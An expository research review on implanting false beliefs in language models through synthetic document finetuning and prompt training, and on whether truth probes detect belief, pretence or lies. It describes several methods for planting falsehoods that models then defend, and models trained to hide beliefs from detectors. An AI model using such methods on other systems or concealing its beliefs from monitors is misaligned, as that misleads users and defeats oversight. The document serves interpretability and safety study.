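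The subjects in the study varied widely in frequency. In a supplement, Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, a public training corpus, and found that depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common, while the names of particular medicines were among the rarest. The unchanged test scores also fit the idea that misinformation mainly affects the subjects it is about, though general language tests may be poor at detecting medical errors. It is much harder to corrupt what a model learns about the shape of the Earth than what it learns about an obscure medicine, because there is so much accurate text about the Earth's shape.

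Alber and colleagues' remedy checks the model's answers against a database of known medical relationships, so it does not depend on the model to recognise the false claims. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, it caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers planted the falsehoods in all of these experiments. Old books and newspapers contain errors that their writers believed, so models trained only on such text offer a more natural test of what happens when a corpus is wrong. One of the largest is talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on English text published before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Its answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads, according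 to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

This supports the training reading, on which models trained on different text give different answers. But talkie's picture of 2026 comes mostly from missing information rather than a choice between contradictory claims. A better test would use a question on which scientific opinion changed, such as whether there are galaxies beyond the Milky Way. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a suitable family of models, Ranke-4B, whose training text ends at different dates between 1913 and 1946. Astronomers came to accept over that period that other galaxies exist, so the later training texts should contain serious statements on both sides. If the models began to favor the true answer while most of their training text still favored the old one, the frequency of each answer in the text could not fully explain which one they give.

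Such a comparison depends on keeping later text out of the corpus. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their training text by date and built a test of 2,344 historical events, partly to check that their model did not know about events after the cutoff. Asking a current model to answer as if it were 1913 is a poor substitute, because *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. The answers may still draw on discoveries made after 1913.

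## Whether training can make a model hold a plainly false claim

Most of the models in those experiments began with no settled view of the competing claims, either because they were trained from scratch or because the biographies described invented people. A finished assistant is a harder case because its training text already strongly favors "round" over "flat". If such a model tracks only the statistics of text, enough flat-Earth text should make it hold that the Earth is flat as firmly as it now holds that it is round. To hold the claim that firmly, the model would have to plan flights over a disc without a reminder and defend the disc when someone objects, as well as repeat the claim.

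No study seems to have reported results for the claim that the Earth is flat. The nearest evidence comes from other claims that contradict basic science, which were harder to train into models than ordinary falsehoods.

### Writing 40,000 documents about something false

The most thorough test is in *Believe It or Not*. It uses synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which further trains an existing model on many machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. The researchers begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true.

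That description must either include the awkward consequences of the claims or give an invented reason why they don't happen. One of the claims is that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, so that doubling the distance divides the force by eight, rather than by four as it really does. If gravity kept its real strength at the Earth's surface, the pull on the Moon, which is about 60 Earth radii away, would be 60 times weaker than it is, and a circular orbit at that distance would take about seven months.

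A language model then lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. The researchers used 40,000 of these per claim, each about 500 tokens long, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open assistant from Meta, on the mixture with a loss like the one used in pretraining. A short marker in front of each synthetic document taught the model to raise the subject after the marker rather than in every conversation.

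They did this for 24 false facts, usually one per copy of the model, in four classes:

| Class | Example | What the model had read before |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before its knowledge ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
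| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history that contradicts it |

A flat Earth would be egregious, and probably an extreme case, because so much everyday text depends on the Earth's shape.

The researchers also tried two methods that take less compute. One was a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. They tried 20 persuasive prompts and used the best one. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights that link a subject to a fact about it. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, partly because it suits one-sentence facts and these claims came with whole stories.

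### Plausible and egregious facts

The study uses three measures of how deeply a model believes a claim: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for known truths.

The researchers asked a model trained on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The answers depend on the right temperature for a cake, which none of the requests mentioned. Another model was trained on a false story that financial traders unconsciously follow the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to estimate the tuition income of certain graduate programmes, it cited the story's invented brain-scan research as a reason the programmes had grown.

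SDF models used the false claims widely, and so did models given only a persuasive system prompt. In practical tasks such as writing code, both were much worse at using egregiously false claims.

The two methods gave different results when the models were challenged. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the SDF models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model, citing details from the invented story. The SDF models were again weaker on egregious falsehoods, which they rarely chose when the researchers showed them full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was correct.

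To test whether the SDF models were only pretending to believe the claim, the researchers compared them with the original model, which they instructed to pretend that the claim was true. The pretending model answered direct questions as well as a believer would. But in scenarios where a wrong answer would do harm, it gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model, at least for subtle claims and for events before the model's knowledge cutoff. This is fairly good evidence that SDF does something different from instructing a model to pretend.

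The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. Letting it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, barely changed its belief in them. It switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, usually towards the truth when the false fact was egregious and away from it when the false fact was plausible. Larger models were no more resistant to the training than smaller ones, over a range from 1 billion to 72 billion weights.

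External evidence had a much bigger effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, belief in the implanted facts fell sharply. But the original model accepted the falsehood about as readily when a search result supported it. This suggests that the drop mostly reflects deference to authoritative documents rather than the model recovering what it knew.

### The model that used an inverse-cube law and rejected it

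The gravity model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the false law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the same law and asked what was wrong with the text, it correctly identified the law as false.

The wording of the request can't fully explain why the gravity model identified its implanted law as false. "What is false here?" implies that something is, and a model could guess that it is the boldest claim in the text. But models with more plausible implanted facts received the same request and typically failed to find the falsehood. The gravity model must have retained some information that the law was wrong.

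This resembles what Pham and colleagues found with contradictory biographies, where a model that gave one version still contained the other. It is also the closest case so far to the belief reading of Chomsky's sentence, that one model treats both claims as true. The gravity model relied on the false law to solve problems. But it judged that law false only when it acted as a critic, and nobody reports that it used the true law to solve other problems.

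Similarly, a student who has crammed the wrong formula may use it throughout an exam and still sense that it is wrong on seeing it in print. It seems more natural to say that the wrong formula became a habit without replacing what the student knew than to say that the student believes both formulas. The same description fits the gravity model.

### Implanted facts inside the model

For the third measure, the researchers trained a standard truth probe on 200 multiple-choice questions about entries in an encyclopedic database, with right and wrong answers attached. The questions covered general knowledge unrelated to the implanted facts. The researchers checked that the probe also worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements, then applied it to the implanted claims.

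The probe usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original truth as false. This reversal was uncommon only for the most egregious falsehoods. But the probe also showed it in models that had only been given a persuasive prompt, and those models abandoned the claim under pressure. A standard probe may therefore detect what a model assumes in the current conversation rather than a lasting belief.

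The researchers also used a stricter test, called adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included in the test 20 more subjects they had not trained it on. They fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the one left out. If a single direction in the activations generally separates implanted falsehoods from truths, this method has a good chance of finding it.

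The probe caught most of the claims, including the egregious ones. It missed all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. This kind of probe did not distinguish those claims from ordinary knowledge.

A model might represent a claim differently because of some quirk in how it learned it, so the researchers warn against concluding that the model secretly disbelieved the falsehoods that the probe caught. They had implanted true facts to rule out one such quirk, that a claim came from synthetic documents. They found that the probe relied on some features related to truth, but also on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text does, so a model trained on 40,000 such articles about the new law of gravity might well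 represent the law as true but surprising.

### Saying the falsehood while favouring the truth

A less careful kind of training can change what a model says while leaving much else about the model unchanged. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five grades of wrongness. When the question was where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mild error was Madrid, and an extreme one was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

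Three tests of the trained model gave conflicting results. Its own answers to new questions were about as wrong as those it was trained on. But when the researchers offered it the true answer and five wrong ones as options A to F and measured the probability it gave each letter, it still favoured the true answer. The more absurd the training answers were, the less clearly a truth probe on the model's activations separated answers of that kind from the truth.

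Part of this may be because training on written answers didn't change how the model picks a letter. In *Believe It or Not*, SDF models gave similar results on open questions and on choices between two answers, so a claim may transfer between formats better when the model is trained on a large and varied set of documents. The wrong answers here were also unrelated to each other, so they gave the model no alternative picture of the world to adopt.

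In the second half of the study, the researchers took 12 facts that the model already held firmly, including the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and generated two sets of false answers for each. For the first set, they told the model writing the answers to be wrong in a particular way, for example by assuming that Remain had won by 52% to 48%, and never to admit it. For the second, they described a world in which the falsehood was true, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be so. They deleted these instructions before training, so the trained model saw only the questions and answers. Any difference between the results had to come from how the answers were written.

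To measure how much of the original belief survived, they compared a truth probe's scores for true and false statements of the fact:

margin = (average score, true − average score, false) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true statements average 1.5, the false ones average 0.3, and the standard deviation is 2. The margin is then 0.6, and the true statements still have the higher average. If the averages were 0.2 and 1.0 instead, the margin would be −0.4, and the false statements would have the higher average.

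Most of the models given the coherent story scored below zero, meaning they ranked the falsehood above the truth, whereas those given only an instruction to be wrong tended to rank the truth higher. Both kinds of model stated the falsehood when asked, so a simple question would not have told them apart. The more the truth outranked the stated falsehood, the more often the model gave harmful or otherwise concerning answers to unrelated questions. That is a correlation across a dozen facts, so it doesn't prove that the conflict between what a model said and what it ranked higher caused the bad behaviour.

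Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used coherent stories that resemble the world descriptions behind SDF, though they did not test SDF itself. Consistency helped in SDF too. Belief grew considerably stronger when the synthetic documents agreed better with the description and stated the claim more directly, while making them more realistic mattered much less. Krestnikov's small models likewise responded very differently to errors that agree with one another than to errors that don't.

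### One model for any false fact

SDF needs a new round of training for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to accept any fact in its prompt. They put a fact inside a labelled tag, followed it with a document that assumed the fact, and trained the model to write the document. After doing this for many facts, they tested the model with new ones in the tag. For example, they stated that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked roughly how far above sea level Canada's capital is.

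Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without citing the prompt as its source, either in the answer or in the model's written reasoning. An answer that begins "the provided facts state" counts as a failure, because people don't talk that way about things they know. On simple questions, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase in that range added about 0.1.

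These figures somewhat overstate the method's success, because the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was only about 0.16 after 100 training facts and 0.6 after 4,000. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of responses acted on the fact, but at most 20% did so without citing the prompt, so most of the apparent belief was the model following the prompt. Egregious facts were again the hardest to implant, and models abandoned these beliefs under pressure from a persistent user more easily than they abandoned SDF beliefs.

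Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens to look for signs of disagreement in the model's activations that might not appear in its output. The lens estimates which words the activations in a middle layer make the model more likely to write, even if it never writes them. They counted how many of the ten strongest words were ones such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model had read the fact in its prompt.

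| Model | Fact in the prompt | Words for falsity among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on a single fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on a single fact | Another false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | True | 0.010 |

The original model noticed the falsehoods, and the model trained on tagged facts did not appear to. But a model can fail to object to a claim without accepting it. The researchers also put plainly false statements in the system prompt without the tag. The original model's count was 1.74, and the trained models' counts were 0.31 to 0.34. Training had therefore made the models more likely to let falsehoods pass even without the tag, which would lower the count whether or not they believed the falsehoods.

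The researchers then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate further but made it less informative. Suppose 40 of 100 responses use a false fact silently, 40 use it and cite the prompt, and 20 reject it. The belief rate is 0.4. If training only teaches the model to stop citing the prompt, the rate doubles to 0.8 even though the model's beliefs haven't changed. In one discarded run, the rate reached 1.0 and the model had almost stopped writing out its reasoning.

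Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge the problem, and they ran their main tests on kinds of question they had not rewarded. The lens reading was not part of the reward, so it is harder to dismiss. After reinforcement learning, the model more often abandoned a fact when a user pushed back if the lens reading for that fact contained more words for falsity. The correlation was modest, at −0.37, and there was none before reinforcement learning.

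### What each view can make of this

Someone who thinks that models track only text could argue that egregious facts resisted training because the researchers supplied too little text. Forty thousand documents contain about 20 million tokens, which is little compared with all the physics, engineering and astronomy in a web-sized corpus. Belief in egregious facts was still rising as the number of documents reached 40,000. The probability that the original model gave to a falsehood also predicted fairly well how deeply SDF would implant it. These results fit the view that belief shifts gradually as new text accumulates against the old, but no experiment has yet used enough new text to show whether belief in a plain falsehood eventually stops rising.

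The variety of the training text matters as well as the amount. In one comparison, *Believe It or Not* kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how different they were from one another. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much worse when the model had to apply the claim to something else. How often a claim appears can't explain this gap by itself, but an explanation that also includes what the claim appears alongside can.

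The reversal of the standard probe is awkward for the view that models mark claims as true. If they do, ordinary training can move the mark from a truth to a corresponding falsehood, so the mark records what the model has come to accept, whether or not it is true. There is also some evidence that SDF blurs the mark for claims beyond the one it trains. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the "Ondari River". The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. After SDF on a single false fact, the average rose to 0.343, although the model was as sure as before about things that do exist.

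If models learn who says what, as the speaker view holds, then a document from an obviously unreliable source should teach a model about that source without changing its other answers. This prediction partly failed. *Believe It or Not* put a notice at the top of every synthetic document, saying that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregiously false claims but had almost no effect on belief in the others, even though the models could recognise the documents as false when asked. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, to fictional ones or to nobody also made little difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find that models learn to trust reliable sources, but their sources had a record of being right or wrong, unlike those in *Believe It or Not*.

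Another variation strongly supported the speaker view. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt gave the false story, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. The model repeated the falsehoods throughout training but stopped asserting them once the researchers removed the instruction. They think the training changed a role-playing part of the model and left its usual, truthful character unchanged. When the same instruction appeared in documents instead, it prevented belief only in egregious falsehoods and weakened belief in others. A model can apparently repeat a falsehood without believing it if it has a separate character to assign it to, but a warning label alone does not seem to create one.

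Real flat-Earth text falls between these cases. It has no warning or pretence, but a recognisable kind of person writes it. An experiment could train one copy of a model on 40,000 documents in the voice of flat-Earth campaigners, and another on atlases, school lessons and airline manuals written as if the Earth were flat. Each copy could then estimate the flying distance from Sydney to Santiago, which is about 11,300 kilometres on a globe and about 25,700 on the usual flat-Earth map, with the North Pole at the centre. If the speaker view is right, only the second copy should give the longer distance.

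## Whether the internal signal tracks truth or something else

Truth probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true, even in models that had only read a persuasive prompt, so it is unclear what the probes detect. Researchers fit them on statements they can label with confidence, and in such statements truth usually goes together with other properties. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) note that a probe might detect that a statement is true and contains no negation, that it is true and commonly believed, or just that a certain person believes it. A probe that detected any of these would have scored well on the datasets they used.

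### Four sentences about the Earth

A signal that tracks truth would treat some sentences differently from one that tracks something else. In the table, "high" means the signal groups the sentence with truths, and "low" means it groups the sentence with falsehoods.

| Sentence | Truth | Familiar wording | Common belief | A character's opinion | What the assistant would endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
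| "The Earth is flat" | Low | High | Low | No character | Low |
| "The Earth is not flat" | High | High | High | No character | High |
| "Flat-Earthers say the Earth is flat" | High | High | High | High | High |
| "The Earth is flat", in a novel set on a flat Earth | Low | High | Low | High | Depends on the request |

The first sentence separates truth from familiarity, because it is false but a model will have read it many times. The novel separates truth from a character's opinion. The sentence about flat-Earthers tests whether a probe responds to the whole sentence. It is true but ends with the same four words as the first, so a probe that responded only to those words would rate it low.

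None of the four separates truth from common belief, since most people are right about the Earth's shape. On the first three, what the assistant would endorse also matches the truth, but researchers can make the two differ by telling the assistant to give wrong answers.

### Probes that failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model from Meta, and added negated statements. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

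| Layer | Ordinary science statements | Negated, after fitting on ordinary statements only | Negated, after also fitting on negated statements about companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

A probe like those in the middle column would probably classify "The Earth is not flat" as false. The probes in the last column were trained on the ordinary version of every test statement and still did little better than guessing. Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method was no better, at 50% to 57% accuracy. Its probe on the last layer gave ordinary statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect negation.

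A year later, *Truth is Universal* explained the failure by splitting the signal into two parts:

activation ≈ average for the topic + τ × t_G + τ × p × t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both ordinary and negated statements. The polarity direction t_P points from false to true in ordinary statements but from true to false in negated ones. In an invented example, the general part has size 1 and the polarity part has size 2.

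| Sentence | General part | Polarity part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Earth is round" | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| "The Earth is flat" | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| "The Earth is not flat" | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| "The Earth is not round" | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The two parts always agree in ordinary statements, so a probe fitted only on such statements isn't trained to separate them and picks up something like their sum. It then misclassifies both negated sentences, while a probe that used only the general part would classify all four sentences correctly.

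On Llama 3 8B, the general direction had a ranking score of 0.98 for ordinary and negated statements together. This is the same measure as in the Pythia tests, where guessing gives 0.5 and a score near 0 means the probe has the order backwards. The direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, which the researchers had not used to fit it.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a model similar to the Llama 3 8B studied in *Truth is Universal*. In layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had a ranking score near 0 on negated statements. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. Their shares were equal at layer 12, the layer *Truth is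 Universal* had studied, and the general direction dominated from the middle layers onwards. The two-part structure therefore looks like a stage in the model's processing.

This can't be the whole explanation for the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann had looked at late layers. They used an older model and a more flexible probe, and either might have contributed. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* suggests the probe mattered. It found that new probes fitted on negated statements separated true from false about as well as probes fitted on the original statements.

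### Familiar wording

Marks and Tegmark's results on negated statements about cities contradict the simplest familiarity explanation, that the signal tracks only how familiar a statement is. But a model might still distinguish true statements from false ones only when the wording is familiar.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested this by rewriting statements without changing their meaning. Some versions had typos or stray punctuation, some used the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), and others were in French or Spanish. The researchers measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is higher for text that the model predicts less well. They also fitted new probes on each version, so a lower score would reflect a change in the model's activations and not just a probe that had learned the wrong thing.

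On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had ranking scores of at least 0.96 on the original versions of Azaria and Mitchell's statements. The scores fell as the wording became less familiar. On a broader set of exam questions, they fell about as fast for the questions the model answered correctly as for the full set. Translation affected the scores more than would be expected from the perplexity of the translated text.

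A signal that only measured familiarity would rate "The Earth is flat" high, along with every other well-known falsehood, and could not separate true from false among equally familiar statements. The results suggest instead that a model works out whether a statement is true less reliably when the wording is strange. "Flat, the Earth is" should produce the same signal as "The Earth is flat", only weaker.

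It is hard to say how much weaker. Typos make text harder to read for people too, and the researchers accept that some of their alterations are unlikely in normal use. The effect of translation is more worrying, since French text is normal input. But a machine translated those statements, whereas a native speaker checked the German ones in *Truth is Universal*, so translation errors may explain part of the difference.

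Probes can also do worse on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe fitted on lists of two cities had a ranking score of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe fitted on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes for arithmetic worked on single operations but did much worse on sums with two or three.

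This limits what a probe can show about a model's grasp of the Earth's shape. A model can recall that the Earth is not flat, but it has to work out whether a flight would be shorter on a disc than on a globe. A probe that correctly classifies the simple claim may do little better than chance on its consequences.

### Common belief

It is harder to rule out that the signal tracks common belief, partly because of how the statements are labeled. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset labels as true the statement that humans have five senses. Most people accept this, but Levinstein and Herrmann point out that it isn't clearly true. A probe that tracked popular opinion would still be scored as correct on it.

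Checking for logical consistency doesn't solve this problem. The probability that a statement is true and the probability that it is false add up to 1, but so do these:

P(true and commonly believed) + P(false or not commonly believed) = 1

A method that only looks for pairs of probabilities that add up to 1 therefore can't tell "true" from "true and commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann note that testing against more of the rules of probability would eliminate some alternatives to "true", but far from all.

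Popular misconceptions make a better test because truth and common belief disagree about them. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, probes separated true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions well above chance. But the probes had been fitted on other TruthfulQA questions, so they might have learned to recognize what sounds like a myth rather than what is false.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested unsupervised methods, which need no labels, on the same questions using DeepMind's Chinchilla. Accuracy was poor with a plain prompt but improved when the prompt introduced Professor Smith, the careful expert from the original TruthfulQA study, or included only his instructions to take questions literally and avoid common myths. The true answers were the same under every prompt, so the methods were sensitive to something besides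 truth.

Neither study fitted a probe on uncontroversial facts and then applied it to misconceptions, which would be a more direct test. If such a probe classified a popular myth as true in a model that answers questions about the myth correctly, the probe would probably be tracking common belief.

### A character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether unsupervised methods would find a character's opinion instead of the right answer. They gave Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative and added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The prompt said that Alice was an expert and that everyone copied her answers. The methods, including Burns and colleagues' Contrast-Consistent Search, predicted Alice's opinion accurately but were poor at predicting whether the review was positive or negative.

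This can happen because Contrast-Consistent Search penalises a probe only for inconsistency and lack of confidence. Suppose a probe gives "positive" a probability of 1 and "negative" a probability of 0 whenever Alice says "positive", and does the reverse whenever she says "negative". The penalty is then zero, regardless of the review's content. A probe can reach zero penalty in the same way by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. When the researchers randomly ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", many of the probes learned to detect which word it was.

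In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies, because she dislikes capitalism, and right answers about everything else, but it never gave her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes then gave the answers Alice would give about companies, while staying accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

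These experiments are strong evidence against the method but weaker evidence about the model. A supervised probe, fitted on labelled answers, worked well in all of them, so the right answer could still be read from the activations. The researchers accept that their probes may not have found Alice's opinion. In the version with explicit opinions, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one Alice had used.

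### The answer an assistant should give

Developers train assistants to give true answers, so in normal use the true answer and the answer the model should give are nearly always the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, separated the two by telling Google's Gemma 3 27B that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. They then added examples, one of which answered "Yes" to whether the Earth is larger than the sun.

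The researchers had fitted a probe to the model's activations at the word "Yes" or "No" in simple yes-or-no questions outside the game. A truth signal would still favour the true answer on opposite day. Instead, after a few exchanges, the probe scored the false answers to new science questions as more "factual" than the true ones, as expected of a signal for the appropriate answer. Gemma's own accuracy on such questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as the game required.

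An ordinary truth probe on an assistant may therefore detect something closer to the answer the situation calls for. The model still encoded the truth, though. When Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day examples when fitting the probe, they found a direction that separated true from false answers both inside and outside the game.

### Signals that reverse during a conversation

Even the improved probe became unreliable in long conversations. Lampinen and colleagues fed Gemma existing conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In another, it starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god.

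On general science questions, the probe separated true from false answers about as well as before. But on questions about the subject of each conversation, the signal reversed, and the probe now classified answers as true that it had classified as false at the start. Gemma's own accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero. In a third conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the signal switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was.

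Fiction changed the signal much less than the conversations did. The signal for questions about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed after Gemma had apparently written a long story about one at a user's request. A story about a conscious language model had a somewhat larger effect.

On this evidence, a model that has just written a novel set on a flat Earth should still rate "The Earth is flat" as false when a user asks about it, but an assistant that has spent several exchanges speaking as a flat-Earther might not. Both predictions are based on conversations about subjects other than the shape of the Earth.

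The consciousness results are also hard to interpret because the researchers had to treat denying conscious experience as the true answer. Nobody can verify that answer the way they can check a fact about the sun. The conversation about chakras avoids some of this difficulty, but the researchers tested only a few conversations. The effect was weaker in a Gemma model with 12 billion weights and nearly absent in one with 4 billion.

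This is in some tension with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that a model's internal signal barely changed when it played historical figures. One possible explanation is that a single instruction to play someone affects a model less than many turns in character. Another is that the signal moves only on subjects the character has talked about, as it did in Gemma.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play rather than changes in what the model knows. The rapid switching during the argument supports this interpretation, as does the partial return towards factual answers after they added an exchange in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras. These results fit the speaker view well. They are harder to explain on the truth-marking view, which predicts that the mark should stay the same while the character talks. However, the mark mostly did stay the same for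 the science questions and the stories, which gives the truth-marking view some support.

### One truth direction or several

The mixed results may mean that models have more than one truth signal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that some directions separate true from false on almost every kind of statement, some on only a few kinds, and others on just one.

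The tests were mainly on Llama 3.3 70B and used five types of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, ethical behaviour and facts about fiction. Probes fitted on any one type worked well on the others. Frodo never existed, so a signal that groups "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is not strictly tracking truth about the real world. It may track what is correct given the subject, as people usually do when they talk about novels. If so, the signal for "The Earth is flat" in a novel could depend on whether the model reads the sentence as being about the story or about the planet.

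The same probes failed on two other tests, with ranking scores of about 0.55. In the first, a user claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and gave an answer to a science question. The researchers counted it as a lie when the model switched from its original answer to the user's. A probe for what the assistant is willing to endorse would fail here, because the assistant endorses its answer whether or not it has switched. But the model might have come to believe the user's answer because of the claimed expertise, in which case it wasn't lying.

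In the second, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe that tracked literal truth would rank the statements backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked obedience to the instruction would score near 1. The probe scored 0.55, so the instruction seems to have scrambled the signal rather than reversed it.

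Post-training made the first problem worse. For the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes fitted on the other types except ethics scored 0.74 on answers that gave in to the user. For the assistant versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. This is some evidence that training a model to be an assistant changes how it represents truth, although even the base models' scores were modest.

A probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on each, including those two. So a broad truth direction exists, but researchers may miss it if they fit a probe on only one kind of statement.

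Comparing probes by the angle between their directions can also mislead. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and weights on the latter make almost no difference to a probe's verdicts. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, which records how much the activations vary:

similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √[(w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and that two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that they nearly contradict each other. But their weighted similarity is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09) = 0.998, and they would agree almost everywhere. In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred from one dataset to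 another, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the truth direction they found with the question was almost at right angles to the one they found without it. They measured the angle in the ordinary way, so it doesn't prove much by itself. But when they tested the probes trained without the question on prompts that included it, the scores for simple facts dropped sharply in some layers. The model seems to produce somewhat different signals when it reads a sentence and when it prepares to judge one.

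It is also unclear whether models use the broad direction. When Ying and colleagues shifted Llama 8B's activations along it, the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions fell slightly, while shifts along most of the narrower directions raised it slightly. Ying and colleagues suggest that the broad direction may just be a combination of narrower ones, which a probe can detect but the model doesn't use. But Marks and Tegmark's direction, derived from statements about cities, did change whether a model labeled statements about Spanish words as true or false, so at least some signals that carry over between subjects affect a model's output. Labeling statements may depend on such a signal more than answering questions does.

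### How much a probe's verdict can support

Lie detection is a demanding test of these methods because it requires models that assert things they believe are false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four detectors, two of them probes on activations. Across 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, all four detected prompted lies better in more capable models.

He also tested them on 13 models trained to hide a belief, which he had verified from their written reasoning. Both probes did much worse on these models, as did a detector based on output probabilities. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy when lies and honest answers were weighted equally. The comparison partly favours the judge, because Cooney had selected beliefs that were readable in the reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims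 about what a model believes.

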